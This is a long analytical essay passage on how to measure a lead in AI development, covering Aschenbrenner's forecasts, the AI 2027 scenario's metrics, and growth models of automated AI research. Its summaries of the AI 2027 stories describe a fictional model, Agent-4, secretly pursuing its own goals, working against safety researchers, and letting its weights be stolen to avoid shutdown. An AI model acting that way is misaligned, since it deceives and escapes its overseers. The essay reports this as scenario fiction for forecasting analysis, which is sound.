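Aschenbrenner's most important forecast for measuring the lead was that open models would fall behind. In *From GPT-4 to AGI* he wrote that open source would have "a much harder time competing" as the key ideas became proprietary. He expected a few American companies to be far ahead, with an advantage equivalent to having 10 times, 100 times or more compute.

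This appears to have been wrong. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. If effective compute grows one OOM a year, four months is a ratio of 2.2, far below 10. Harris concluded that Aschenbrenner had failed to foresee that China would innovate independently and that open models would thrive. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the secrets were hard to keep because anybody can copy stolen weights without limit, and algorithms spread through papers and reverse engineering. States could control nuclear weapons, by contrast, by controlling uranium-235 and plutonium-239.

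The defence of the forecast is that it was conditional. Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be far ahead unless their secrets leaked, and he thought that without better security they would leak within 12 to 24 months. Harris's review found security roughly as inadequate as Aschenbrenner had described. On this reading, he predicted a small lag if his advice was ignored. A commenter on the review argued that Chinese companies only distil other developers' models and that China has no frontier developers. Another, who had publicly graded the forecast as Aschenbrenner's clearest miss, wondered whether "right mechanism, wrong conclusion" might be fairer.

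The condition keeps a narrow gap from refuting the forecast, but it also makes the forecast hard to test, because a wide gap would count as evidence that secrets are valuable and a narrow one as evidence that they leaked. Testing it requires knowing how the followers caught up. If they mainly distilled the leader's models, locking up the secrets wouldn't have preserved the lead, because distillation only requires access to a model's answers. If they mainly relied on their own research, the secrets were never worth a factor of 10. Only theft, and perhaps hiring away researchers, would support the case for security in *Situational Awareness*, and the known thefts are too small to explain the narrow gap.

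Anthropic has since used the same kind of condition in two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028. It argues that democracies start from a position of great strength and mostly need to avoid squandering it. In the scenario where they fail, China catches up or even pulls ahead "on the back of American compute", so the lead is lost through access to American chips as well as through leaked ideas.

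Whatever its cause, a four-month lead is longer than the one to two months Aschenbrenner feared but much shorter than the year or two he thought safe. A leader that stopped for his six months of alignment research would be overtaken before it finished. The four-month figure leaves out any release gap, though, which would give the leader more time.

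## AI 2027 (2025): months of lag, compute share and research speed

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published ten months after Aschenbrenner's essays, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain until it builds superintelligence at the end of 2027. OpenBrain is the leading developer and has to decide whether its lead is big enough for it to pause. The lead writer, Daniel Kokotajlo, had argued in 2019 that a lead of months could be decisive. In November 2025 the writers added a note to the online edition (AI Futures Project, *AI 2027*) saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for such systems and that their median dates were somewhat later.

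AI 2027 measures OpenBrain's lead in months of lag, share of the world's AI compute, and how much AI speeds up each side's research. These measures often differ on how large the lead is.

### OpenBrain's lead up to August 2027

In AI 2027, the other companies are 3 to 9 months behind OpenBrain in late 2025. The strongest Chinese developer is DeepCent, a stand-in for companies such as DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, and China has about 12% of the world's AI compute.

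The six months is an estimate of the true lag, including models that OpenBrain hasn't released. Kokotajlo and colleagues pointed out that DeepSeek released its R1 model only a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1, but they thought the real gap was wider because OpenAI had presumably had a similar model for a few months before the launch.

OpenBrain starts to widen its lead because it uses its own models for research. In early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster with their help. By January 2027 the latest version of its Agent-1 model doubles the unassisted pace, and the new Agent-2 triples it. DeepCent has weaker models, so it falls further behind on algorithms.

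In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights. If DeepCent was still six months behind, its best model was about as good as OpenBrain's was in August 2026 and would have sped up research by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Agent-2 triples the pace of research, and OpenBrain has had it for only a month or two. The theft doesn't give DeepCent any chips, though, and OpenBrain still has twice as much compute.

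China's leaders had debated whether to steal Agent-1 or wait for a better model, since they expected to succeed only once. The timing matters because a theft brings the follower level with the leader only at that moment, and the follower must then keep up on its own. By August, DeepCent is two months behind again. Its AI speeds up research tenfold, compared with 25-fold for OpenBrain, and it has 10% of the world's compute, compared with OpenBrain's 20%.

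Without the theft, DeepCent would still have been six months behind in August, with the threefold speed-up OpenBrain had in February instead of a tenfold one.

The theft also makes a Chinese developer OpenBrain's nearest follower. In July, OpenBrain's American competitors release models that approach what it had in January, so they are about six months behind, at least judging by their releases.

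### The research speed multiplier

The scenario calls the speed-up from AI the "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means a developer makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, specifies that "without" means without any AI from after 2024, and that both cases assume little growth in computing power (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025).

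The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to run. This makes it much smaller than the speed-up in any one task. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that an AI that codes better than any human could speed up the coding part of research about a hundredfold. They estimate that research as a whole would go only five times faster, because people would still have to choose the experiments and wait for the results. (The scenario itself uses a factor of four.)

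The multiplier also covers only algorithms, which the writers think account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual speed. A tenfold multiplier therefore makes overall progress only about five times faster.

The supplement gives a multiplier for each of four milestones, and estimates how long human researchers would need to get from one to the next without AI help or extra chips:

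| Milestone | Multiplier | Date in the scenario | Human-only time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | March 2027 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | August 2027 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | November 2027 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | December 2027 | – |

A multiplier compares a developer's pace with its own pace without AI, so it isn't well suited to comparing two developers. If DeepCent would do less research than OpenBrain even without AI, because it can run fewer experiments, then ten times DeepCent's normal pace is less than ten times OpenBrain's, and the gap between 10 and 25 understates OpenBrain's advantage. However, AI 2027 seems to put both multipliers on one scale, since it describes DeepCent as going at half OpenBrain's pace "mainly due to the compute deficit".

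### Why two months can be a bigger lead than six

Multiplying the lag in months by OpenBrain's research speed multiplier gives its lead in months of unassisted research. In mid-2026, DeepCent is six months behind and OpenBrain's research runs 1.5 times as fast as normal, so the lead is worth nine months. In August 2027, DeepCent is two months behind, but OpenBrain's multiplier has risen from 10 to 25 during those two months, so the lead is worth 20 to 50 months.

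| Date in the scenario | DeepCent's lag | OpenBrain's multiplier during the lag | Lead in unassisted research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 6 months | about 1.5 | 9 months |
| August 2027 | 2 months | 10 to 25 | 20 to 50 months |
| November 2027, if OpenBrain races on | 3 months | 25 to 250 | 75 to 750 months |

From the first row to the second, the lag falls by two-thirds while the research lead at least doubles. The theft shortens the lag, and automation greatly increases the research each remaining month represents. The milestone table gives a median of 19 years, or 228 months, for the last row.

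The same leads can be expressed in Aschenbrenner's unit. If algorithmic efficiency improves by half an order of magnitude a year, nine months of progress makes algorithms 2.4 times as efficient, and 20 to 50 months makes them 7 to 120 times as efficient. OpenBrain's extra chips would double the August figures.

OpenBrain can't tell from these figures how long it could pause. DeepCent's multiplier in August is 10, the same as OpenBrain's in June, so DeepCent is advancing from that level as fast as OpenBrain did. If this continues, DeepCent reaches OpenBrain's August level in October, and the lag stays at two months even though OpenBrain is researching two and a half times as fast. In the scenario, the lag is still two months in September and October. It grows only if DeepCent takes longer over each step than OpenBrain did, for example because it has fewer chips.

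A lead in research also can't grow without limit, because ideas run out. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a multiplier that suddenly jumps to 100. The cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 might then halve every few days, but perhaps only five to ten times before progress levelled off, for a total gain of 32-fold to about 1,000-fold. OpenBrain's August lead in algorithms could therefore already equal much of the gain still available. A follower that reached the same limit two months later would have caught up, unless the leader had found a new approach by then.

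### How OpenBrain spends its lead

In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers find evidence that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against them, and they want to stop using it. Their opponents answer that DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide, and the scenario has a separate ending for each decision. No one in the story argues that OpenBrain can wait because it is years of research ahead. Measuring the lead in months seems right here, since a pause uses up calendar time.

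In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on. DeepCent falls three months behind by November, and OpenBrain has superintelligence in December. By Bostrom's comparison this should be a strong position, because the whole takeoff from superhuman coder to superintelligence took nine months. But OpenBrain's AI doesn't use the time to defeat China, because it is secretly pursuing its own goals and prefers a slow, reliable route to power. DeepCent's model is superhuman by early 2028, both countries build up their weapons, and the two AIs eventually strike a deal at humanity's expense. A lead worth many years of research doesn't decide the contest between the two countries.

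In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, a model whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 has a research speed multiplier of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. OpenBrain doesn't get back to Agent-4's October level until January 2028, so the pause sets it back about three months. DeepCent needed two months to reach that level, or about 2.7 if American cyberattacks slowed it by a quarter for the whole period. Consistent with these estimates, DeepCent has caught up by December.

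OpenBrain then recovers its lead by gaining compute. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the advanced AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of world compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. By February 2028 its multiplier is 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent.

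From then on, the scenario doesn't give the lag in months. DeepCent is "close behind" in February and "hot on their tails" in April, when OpenBrain reaches superintelligence and decides it has no time for further safety checks. The reader can't tell whether pausing for another month would have lost OpenBrain the race.

### The assumptions about chips and takeoff

The compute shares come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), another of the supplements. Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, the leading company's share to rise from 5–10% to 15–20%, and China's share to stay at about 12%.

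A country's share of compute can be much larger than its best developer's. Dean estimated that at the end of 2024 Chinese users had 14% of the world's AI compute but used only a fifth of it to develop advanced AI, or about 3% of the world total. OpenAI had about 5%. In the scenario, DeepCent reaches 10% mostly because the government gives it the chips that other Chinese companies were using. If China had kept putting only a fifth of its 12% into advanced AI, OpenBrain would have had eight times as much compute as DeepCent in August 2027, instead of twice as much. Centralising Chinese AI may therefore matter as much to the race as the theft.

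The scenario's national compute shares look reasonable. It gives the United States 70% and China 10–12%, while *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of 500 systems, puts them at about 75% and 15% of total performance.

In a forum post, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a critic objected that Dean had basically ignored China as a chip producer. The critic thought that, leaving cost aside, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 could in principle support systems that rivalled Nvidia-based ones within one to three years. The objection is overstated, because Dean does include Chinese production, at a quality about three years behind Nvidia's. In the scenario, two million Huawei chips supply just over half of the compute that China adds in the year to mid-2026. But if Dean underestimated how fast Huawei would improve, the slowdown ending would be weakened most, since OpenBrain regains its lead there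 with chips.

The assumptions about takeoff are much less certain, and Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that they rely heavily on intuition. Their 19 years for the step from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher is the middle of a range from 2.3 to 380 years. With multipliers between 25 and 250, AI would finish the step in at most five weeks at the low end of this range, and a rival three months behind would miss all of it. At the high end, the step would take at least a year and a half, and the same rival would go through most of it alongside the leader. Knowing that the lag was exactly three months would therefore not be enough to tell whether it was large.

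### How the authors graded the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project compared its forecasts for 2025 with what had happened and concluded that progress on the things it could measure was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of the 15 were about compute, and the group didn't want these to dominate the result.

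At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff that fills 2027 would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in compute and staff. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published two months earlier, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its old model did.

Much of that delay came from lower estimates of the multiplier before full automation. The group had thought that AI was already speeding up research noticeably in early 2025, but it lowered its estimates so much that the new one for the end of 2025 was similar to the original one for the scenario's start. The evidence was mixed. In a randomised trial by METR, which tests AI models, software developers took longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools. In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff reported a median doubling of their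 coding speed, but research as a whole would speed up much less.

If the AI research speed multiplier was close to 1 at the end of 2025, a month of lag still equalled about a month of research, so measuring the lead in either unit gave about the same result. The two measures diverge in 2027, which drives the plot, but that divergence depends on a research speed-up that was arriving later than the writers had expected.

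The AI Futures Project judged that the top American companies were within 0 to 2 months of each other, whereas AI 2027 puts rivals 3 to 9 months behind the leader. This difference affects the outcome more than the slower pace does. Takeoff lasts nine months in the scenario, so a rival's lag is between a third of the takeoff and all of it. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the length of takeoff is now about one year, and his co-author Eli Lifland's is about two. A two-month lag is a sixth of the first and a twelfth of the second, so the companies would go through most of the takeoff together.

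The grade covers only 2025. It doesn't test DeepCent's six-month lag, which the scenario dates to the middle of 2026.

In a comment beneath the grading, one reader doubted that any company was in the lead, since they had specialised in different areas, and asked how the group could grade a margin without saying whose it was. The criticism is fair, because a lead of 0 to 2 months could mean that one company is slightly ahead at everything or that three companies each lead at something. The scenario requires a leader in AI research specifically, and the grading doesn't identify one.

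The same reader thought the release gap was much smaller than in the scenario. They had expected a company to keep its best research model internal for at least four months, but the gap now seemed to be about one month. They admitted they were guessing, and they commented before Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from general release later in 2026. Another reader found the evidence on the multiplier too thin to grade because nearly all of it came from people's own impressions. In one Anthropic document, those impressions ranged from a 30% speed-up to 700%.

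### One front-runner or several

Epoch AI's data are also evidence against a single front-runner. According to its *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026), outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have data centres drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The AI Futures Project had given OpenBrain 6 gigawatts for that year, so the scenario was about right on the size of the leader.

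The AI Futures Project took up the criticism in a second story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). Two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, start 2027 only one month behind OpenBrain, and DeepCent is more than six months behind. OpenBrain's lead over both American rivals still grows. In the summary of the original scenario, the group argues that once AI does the research, a few months' delay becomes a huge gap in capability. It was writing about how far the public trails the companies' internal models, but the same reasoning applies to a rival.

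The argument is correct if the lead is measured as an amount of research. At OpenBrain's September multiplier of 50, a rival one month behind is more than four years of unassisted research behind. But with equal chips and equally good methods, the rival would still reach the same level one month later, however fast both were moving, so its lag would not grow to two months.

In the second story, the rivals fall back partly because of their own choices. NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute that goes to safety from 4% to 9%. Elaris avoids a more efficient way of reasoning because people can't monitor it, and loses ground despite having more compute. The story shows that a careful company can lose a close race, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model predicts, but it is weak evidence that automation alone creates a gap between companies that behave alike.

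OpenBrain's lead doesn't last in this version either. Agent-4 expects its makers to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights. The US government then orders Agent-4 shut down, and by early November 2027 China is ahead for the first time. DeepCent has gone from more than six months behind to first place in under a year, helped by two thefts and the shutdown.

Close domestic rivals also make a voluntary pause harder. The pause in the slowdown ending takes about three months, and a company with a competitor one month behind would lose first place long before it finished, so someone would have to stop the competitor too. In both stories the President does this by using the Defense Production Act to move compute between American companies, to OpenBrain in the first and away from it in the second.

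## Models of automated AI research: when a lead grows and when it shrinks

*AI 2027* sets OpenBrain's research multipliers largely by judgement, so the story can't show whether OpenBrain's lead would really have grown. Growth models instead calculate the pace of research at each moment from how good the software already is. In these models, the leader's software advantage grows if each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner, and shrinks if it makes the next one come later.

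### The returns to software research

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, considers a developer whose AI systems do all the work of improving AI software on a fixed number of chips. "Software" here means everything except the chips, including training methods, data and the tools around a model.

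Eth and Davidson's toy example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. But good ideas get harder to find. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress continues but slows down, which they call a fizzle.

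If each software doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then 1.1, and so on, for a total of eight months. In theory, the software becomes infinitely good eight months after automation. Eth and Davidson call this acceleration a software intelligence explosion. It happens only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last. At exactly twice as many, every doubling takes two months.

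The models' predictions depend on r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, stays exponential if r is 1 and slows if r is below 1. Slowing progress can still be fast for a while. With r = 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

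Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. If software doubles every year and cumulative research doubles every two years, r is 2. Eth and Davidson collected these estimates, mostly from Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
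| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The estimate for computer vision, the most relevant to current AI, ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch measured research effort by counting people who had published on the subject, which ignores changes in their quality. It also measured the compute needed to train models, but the number of AI researchers that a stock of chips can run depends on the compute needed to run them. The figure of 4 has the weakest support. Eth and Davidson divided a 28% yearly gain in the median algorithm by the roughly 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computing degrees.

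They then raised the estimates to between 1 and 4, because efficiency figures miss some of the progress, such as better tools around a model and abilities that earlier models lacked. Finally, they halved both ends of the range, to 0.5 and 2, because software research has always had a growing supply of chips and their scenario holds that supply fixed. The final range has 1 near its middle, so the evidence doesn't show whether progress would speed up or slow down.

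### What a fixed lag is worth

The effect on a lead follows from a short calculation. Let S be the software level, meaning how much research a fixed stock of chips can do, and let R be all the research done so far. By the definition of r, S grows in proportion to R^r. After full automation, the research added each month is proportional to S. Combining the two gives

dS/dt = k·S^p, where p = 2 − 1/r

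and k is a constant that depends on the number of chips. So r = 0.7 gives p of about 0.57, r = 1 gives p = 1, and r = 2 gives p = 1.5.

Suppose the follower's software is always as good as the leader's was a time τ earlier. The lag stays at τ, but the ratio between the two software levels behaves differently in each case.

If p = 1, the ratio is constant at e^(kτ). When software doubles every month, a follower three months behind always has one-eighth of the leader's level.

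If p is below 1, the ratio shrinks towards 1. For example, suppose r = 0.7, the first doubling takes one month and the follower is three months behind. The leader is then 5.3 times ahead when the follower automates its own research, but only 1.7 times ahead a year after the leader automated its research and 1.3 times ahead after two years.

If p is above 1, growth diverges at some date T, and at time t the ratio is

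((T − t + τ)/(T − t))^(1/(p−1)).

With p = 1.5 and a lag of three months, the leader is 1.6 times ahead when 12 months remain, 4 times ahead when three months remain and 16 times ahead when one month remains. A leader that wanted to pause would have the same three months at each date, but it could do much more harm or good with its advantage at the end.

Growth is exactly exponential only if r is exactly 1, which Eth and Davidson thought looked implausible at first sight. But they pointed out that people might hold r at 1 by imposing restrictions when progress felt too fast and lifting them when it felt too slow. In the calculation above, a policy that kept growth exponential for everyone would also keep the ratio between leader and follower constant.

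### The AI Futures Model

In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the last, according to the AI Futures Project's comparison of that model with its newer one. This corresponds to p = 1.5 if a doubling of research speed counts as a doubling of software, which is only roughly right. The lead that rises from 1.6 to 16 is therefore close to what the scenario's takeoff model implied.

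The AI Futures Model of December 2025 divides the automation of research into three stages. AI first takes over coding, which lets a developer run experiments faster. It then acquires research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results. In the third stage, which begins once its taste matches that of the best human researcher, AI improves itself without human contribution.

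Forethought had also modelled the speed of an explosion, in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The model starts from trends in how efficiently AI reaches a given performance, and converts every gain into an equivalent number of extra parallel workers. The AI Futures Project considered research taste a more natural unit, because a thousand mediocre researchers sharing a few chips can't run more experiments than ten can, whereas a better researcher learns more from each experiment.

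When only taste improves, each doubling in the new model's median case takes 20% longer than the last. This corresponds to a p of about 0.74, at which a lead in software shrinks. Doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they get faster at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* model. The full model also includes growth in chip supply and improvements in coding, so its takeoffs are faster than these figures suggest. Still, in the group's central case, better software alone no longer makes a lead grow, as it did for OpenBrain. Kokotajlo separately wrote that he didn't expect any company to have as large a lead as OpenBrain's.

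These results depend heavily on inputs that nobody has measured well. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and offers an alternative with eight. One of the 33 controls whether AI gets better at long tasks at an accelerating rate, and changing it could move the predicted date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its parameter values rest on data and that the others are intuitive guesses, but it defends modelling as a way to make such judgements explicit. A percentage such as 38% is therefore a summary of the forecasters' uncertainty, not a measurement.

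### When the leader has more chips

Two developers rarely have the same computing power. If the leader has twice as many chips as the follower, it can run twice as many AI researchers and experiments. Suppose for now that this doubles k.

When r is below 1, the starting lead eventually stops mattering and the chips alone determine the ratio, which settles at 2^(r/(1−r)). For r = 0.7 this is about 5. A follower that stole all the leader's software would start even with the leader, then fall back towards one-fifth of the leader's software level. Its lag in months would also keep growing, because it would need twice as long to reach each new level.

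When r is 1, the developer with more chips eventually overtakes any rival, no matter how far behind it starts, and its advantage then grows without limit.

When r is above 1, a developer that is behind may have no time to overtake, because growth diverges on a fixed date, and what matters is whose growth diverges first. The time a developer needs is S^(1−p)/((p−1)k), so having twice the chips makes up for a software deficit of a factor of 2^(r/(r−1)), which is 4 at r = 2 and about 11 at r = 1.4. A software head start is therefore worth more, relative to chips, when r is higher.

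By the same formula, a follower that steals the leader's software can still fall behind if it has fewer chips. Suppose the leader would take six months to turn the stolen software into superintelligence. A follower with half the chips would take 12 months, so its lag would grow from zero on the day of the theft to six months at superintelligence.

But doubling the chips probably doesn't double the pace. Ten researchers working for a month usually achieve less than one researcher working for ten months, because some duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. Economists call this "stepping on toes". Eth and Davidson expected the effect to be weaker for AI systems, which can share databases and copy themselves. Any such waste still makes the follower's disadvantage smaller than its shortage of chips would suggest.

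*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes three feedback loops, which run through software, chip technology and chip production. The two chip loops are less likely to favour a single AI developer, because a chip designer normally sells a better chip to many customers, including the leader's rivals, whereas a software discovery can stay inside the company that made it.

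### Spillover

So far the follower has learned nothing from the leader except in a theft. A simple equation can add a steady leak. Let the leader's software grow at rate g and let the follower's grow at rate h from its own work. Each year the follower also closes a share σ of the remaining gap through papers, hired staff and distillation. If L is the leader's level and F the follower's, then

dF/dt = h·F + σ·(L − F).

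The follower's share of the leader's level stops changing when it reaches

F/L = σ/(σ + g − h).

If the follower's own research is as fast as the leader's, the share is 1 and the follower catches up completely. Otherwise it settles at a fixed fraction and stays there, even though it is always learning. (This requires σ + g − h to be positive, or the follower would overtake.)

The values below are invented to show how automation changes the result. The rates are continuous, so a rate of 1.2 means growth of about 3.3-fold a year, and 0.8 means about 2.2-fold.

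| Case | g | h | σ | Follower's share of the leader's level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 60% | 5.1 months |
| Automation makes both developers' research 5 times faster | 6 | 4 | 0.6 | 23% | 2.9 months |
| Only the leader automates | 6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 10% | 4.5 months |
| Research and spillover are all 5 times faster | 6 | 4 | 3 | 60% | 1.0 month |

If automation speeds up research but not copying, the follower's software level falls as a share of the leader's. If it speeds up both equally, the share doesn't change. The lag in months falls in every case, so someone who tracked only months would conclude that the follower was gaining even as its software fell from 60% of the leader's level to 10%.

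σ could move either way. AI systems could help a follower reconstruct a method from a short description, or process a stronger model's outputs for training. But rivals can't hire away AI systems, as Bostrom noted, and the leader may keep its best ones for its own use. Nobody has measured σ, and an observed lag fits many combinations of the three rates.

The follower's share also takes time to settle. With the values in the first row, the follower covers half the distance to its settled share in about eight months. After automation, this falls to about three months. If the takeoff is shorter than that, the follower's final share depends mostly on its starting share.

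### Limits on acceleration

A common objection to predictions of a software explosion is that AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Adding a thousand researchers helps little if they are all waiting for the same chips. The AI Futures Model includes this effect, so further gains in coding matter less and less once experiments become the constraint.

The size of the effect depends on how labour and experiments combine. Suppose research output is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by experiments. If the number of experiments is fixed, four times the labour only doubles the output, and progress accelerates only when r is above 2 instead of 1. This is equivalent to halving r, which is about what Eth and Davidson did when they changed their range from 1–4 to 0.5–2.

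Their main reply is that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a researcher could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, everyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. The number of experiments would then rise with the number of AI researchers, and the threshold would return to 1. They also argue that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers might also find bugs before a run starts, stop unpromising runs early and concentrate on improvements that need little computing power, such as better prompts and tools.

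But they concede that useful experiments may have to be close in size to the best current model, in which case experiments would grow along with the frontier and the savings would disappear. They also suspect that past researchers found easy improvements each time a new generation of hardware let them work at a larger scale. With fixed hardware, researchers would not reach new scales, and ideas could run out faster than before.

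This objection applies to leads as well as to speed. If experiments are the constraint, a follower with few chips gains less from stealing the leader's software, and a leader with many chips can lose some secrets and stay ahead. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026) describes an Anthropic scenario of full recursive self-improvement in which only compute limits the pace. In that scenario, the developers' shares of the world's chips would measure the lead better than any comparison of their current models.

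Training also causes delay, because a new algorithm doesn't help until a developer has trained a model with it, which can take months. Eth and Davidson answer that more efficient algorithms also shorten training runs. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project began simulating the leading developer's training run, which made takeoff somewhat slower in its model. To allow for delays that the model might be missing, one of its forecasters also set a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of the simulations. If takeoff lasts at least six months, a follower four months behind would go through at least a third of it alongside the leader, which matters for Bostrom's comparison of the lag with the length of takeoff.

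Finally, fixed hardware must have some limit to what it can do, and r falls towards zero as software approaches that limit. Eth and Davidson doubted that the limit lay just above human ability. They estimated that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, whereas the largest AI training runs in 2025 used close to 10^26. If AI could learn as efficiently as people do, that would be at least a hundredfold improvement, and software could presumably improve beyond that point.

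A ceiling on software improvement makes any lead temporary. Suppose r = 2, the first doubling takes one month, the follower is three months behind and software can improve at most 1,000-fold. The leader reaches the ceiling 3.3 months after automating AI research, when it is more than 800 times ahead. The follower reaches it three months later, and the two are level again. Whether the lead was decisive depends on what the leader did in those three months. A real ceiling would slow progress gradually, so the leader's maximum advantage would be smaller and the follower would take longer to catch up.

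### How much research AI did in 2026

The companies' own figures show that AI did a rapidly growing share of their research in 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. However, a company can produce much more code without making much more progress.

In September Anthropic tried to measure research more directly. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI does, how well they oversee AI agents, and how they divide their compute. The Chinese technology site IT之家 described how Anthropic measured AI's share of its research in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them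 into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate instance of Claude rated each on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

By these ratings, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. The obvious weakness of the ratings is that Claude was judging its own role. Anthropic said it planned to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data so that they could monitor such figures.

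OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the human total. This ratio measures effort and doesn't show how much the agents achieved. They needed human intervention at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of their output.

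In November, OpenAI published further measurements in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks involving the code that runs finished models. This unevenness slows research as a whole, because a project has to wait for its slowest step.

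AI has also improved at research taste, the skill that drives takeoff in the AI Futures Model. In an internal experiment, Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026).

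### From share of work to speed

Automating a large share of research can still speed it up only modestly. Suppose Anthropic's 26% were a share of researchers' time, and Claude now did that part instantly while the rest took as long as before. Research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If AI also halved the time for most of the rest, the speed-up would be larger, but still much smaller than one might expect from the share of code Claude writes.

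Direct estimates of the speed-up vary widely, partly because they cover different things:

| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| METR's study of developers | Coding | 1.04 to 1.2 |
| Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher | Labour in AI research | 1.7 |
| Kokotajlo | Coding | 2 |
| Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | Coding | 4 |
| Anthropic's risk report, August 2026 | AI research as a whole | Significant, but less than 2 |

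The first four come from the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and the last from Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR thought its figures were too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. The staff survey is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them. Anthropic's two figures are compatible, because coding is only one part of research. For research as a whole, a speed-up of 1.2 to 2 times seems most likely for mid-2026, far below the 25-fold speed-up that *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain when its lead becomes most valuable.

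The trend in the coding speed-up matters more than its level. Kokotajlo assumed that the speed-up, minus 1, doubles every five months. He expected AI to automate coding fully at a speed-up of 20. Getting there from a speed-up of 2 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. That would be the spring of 2028, close to the mid-2028 median in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which was earlier than the previous median of late 2029.

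This trend also gives a rough estimate of how the present lag affects coding speed. The AI Futures Project put the best Chinese models about four months behind on Epoch's capabilities index, though it suspected the true gap was larger. If Chinese developers are on the same curve four months later, their coding speed-up is about 1.6 when the leader's is 2, or almost 80% of the leader's pace. When the leader's speed-up reaches 20, theirs is about 12, or 60% of its pace. The difference in research speed would be smaller, since coding is only part of the work. On these figures, automation had barely begun to widen the lead by mid-2026, and most of any widening would come in the final year before coding is fully automated.

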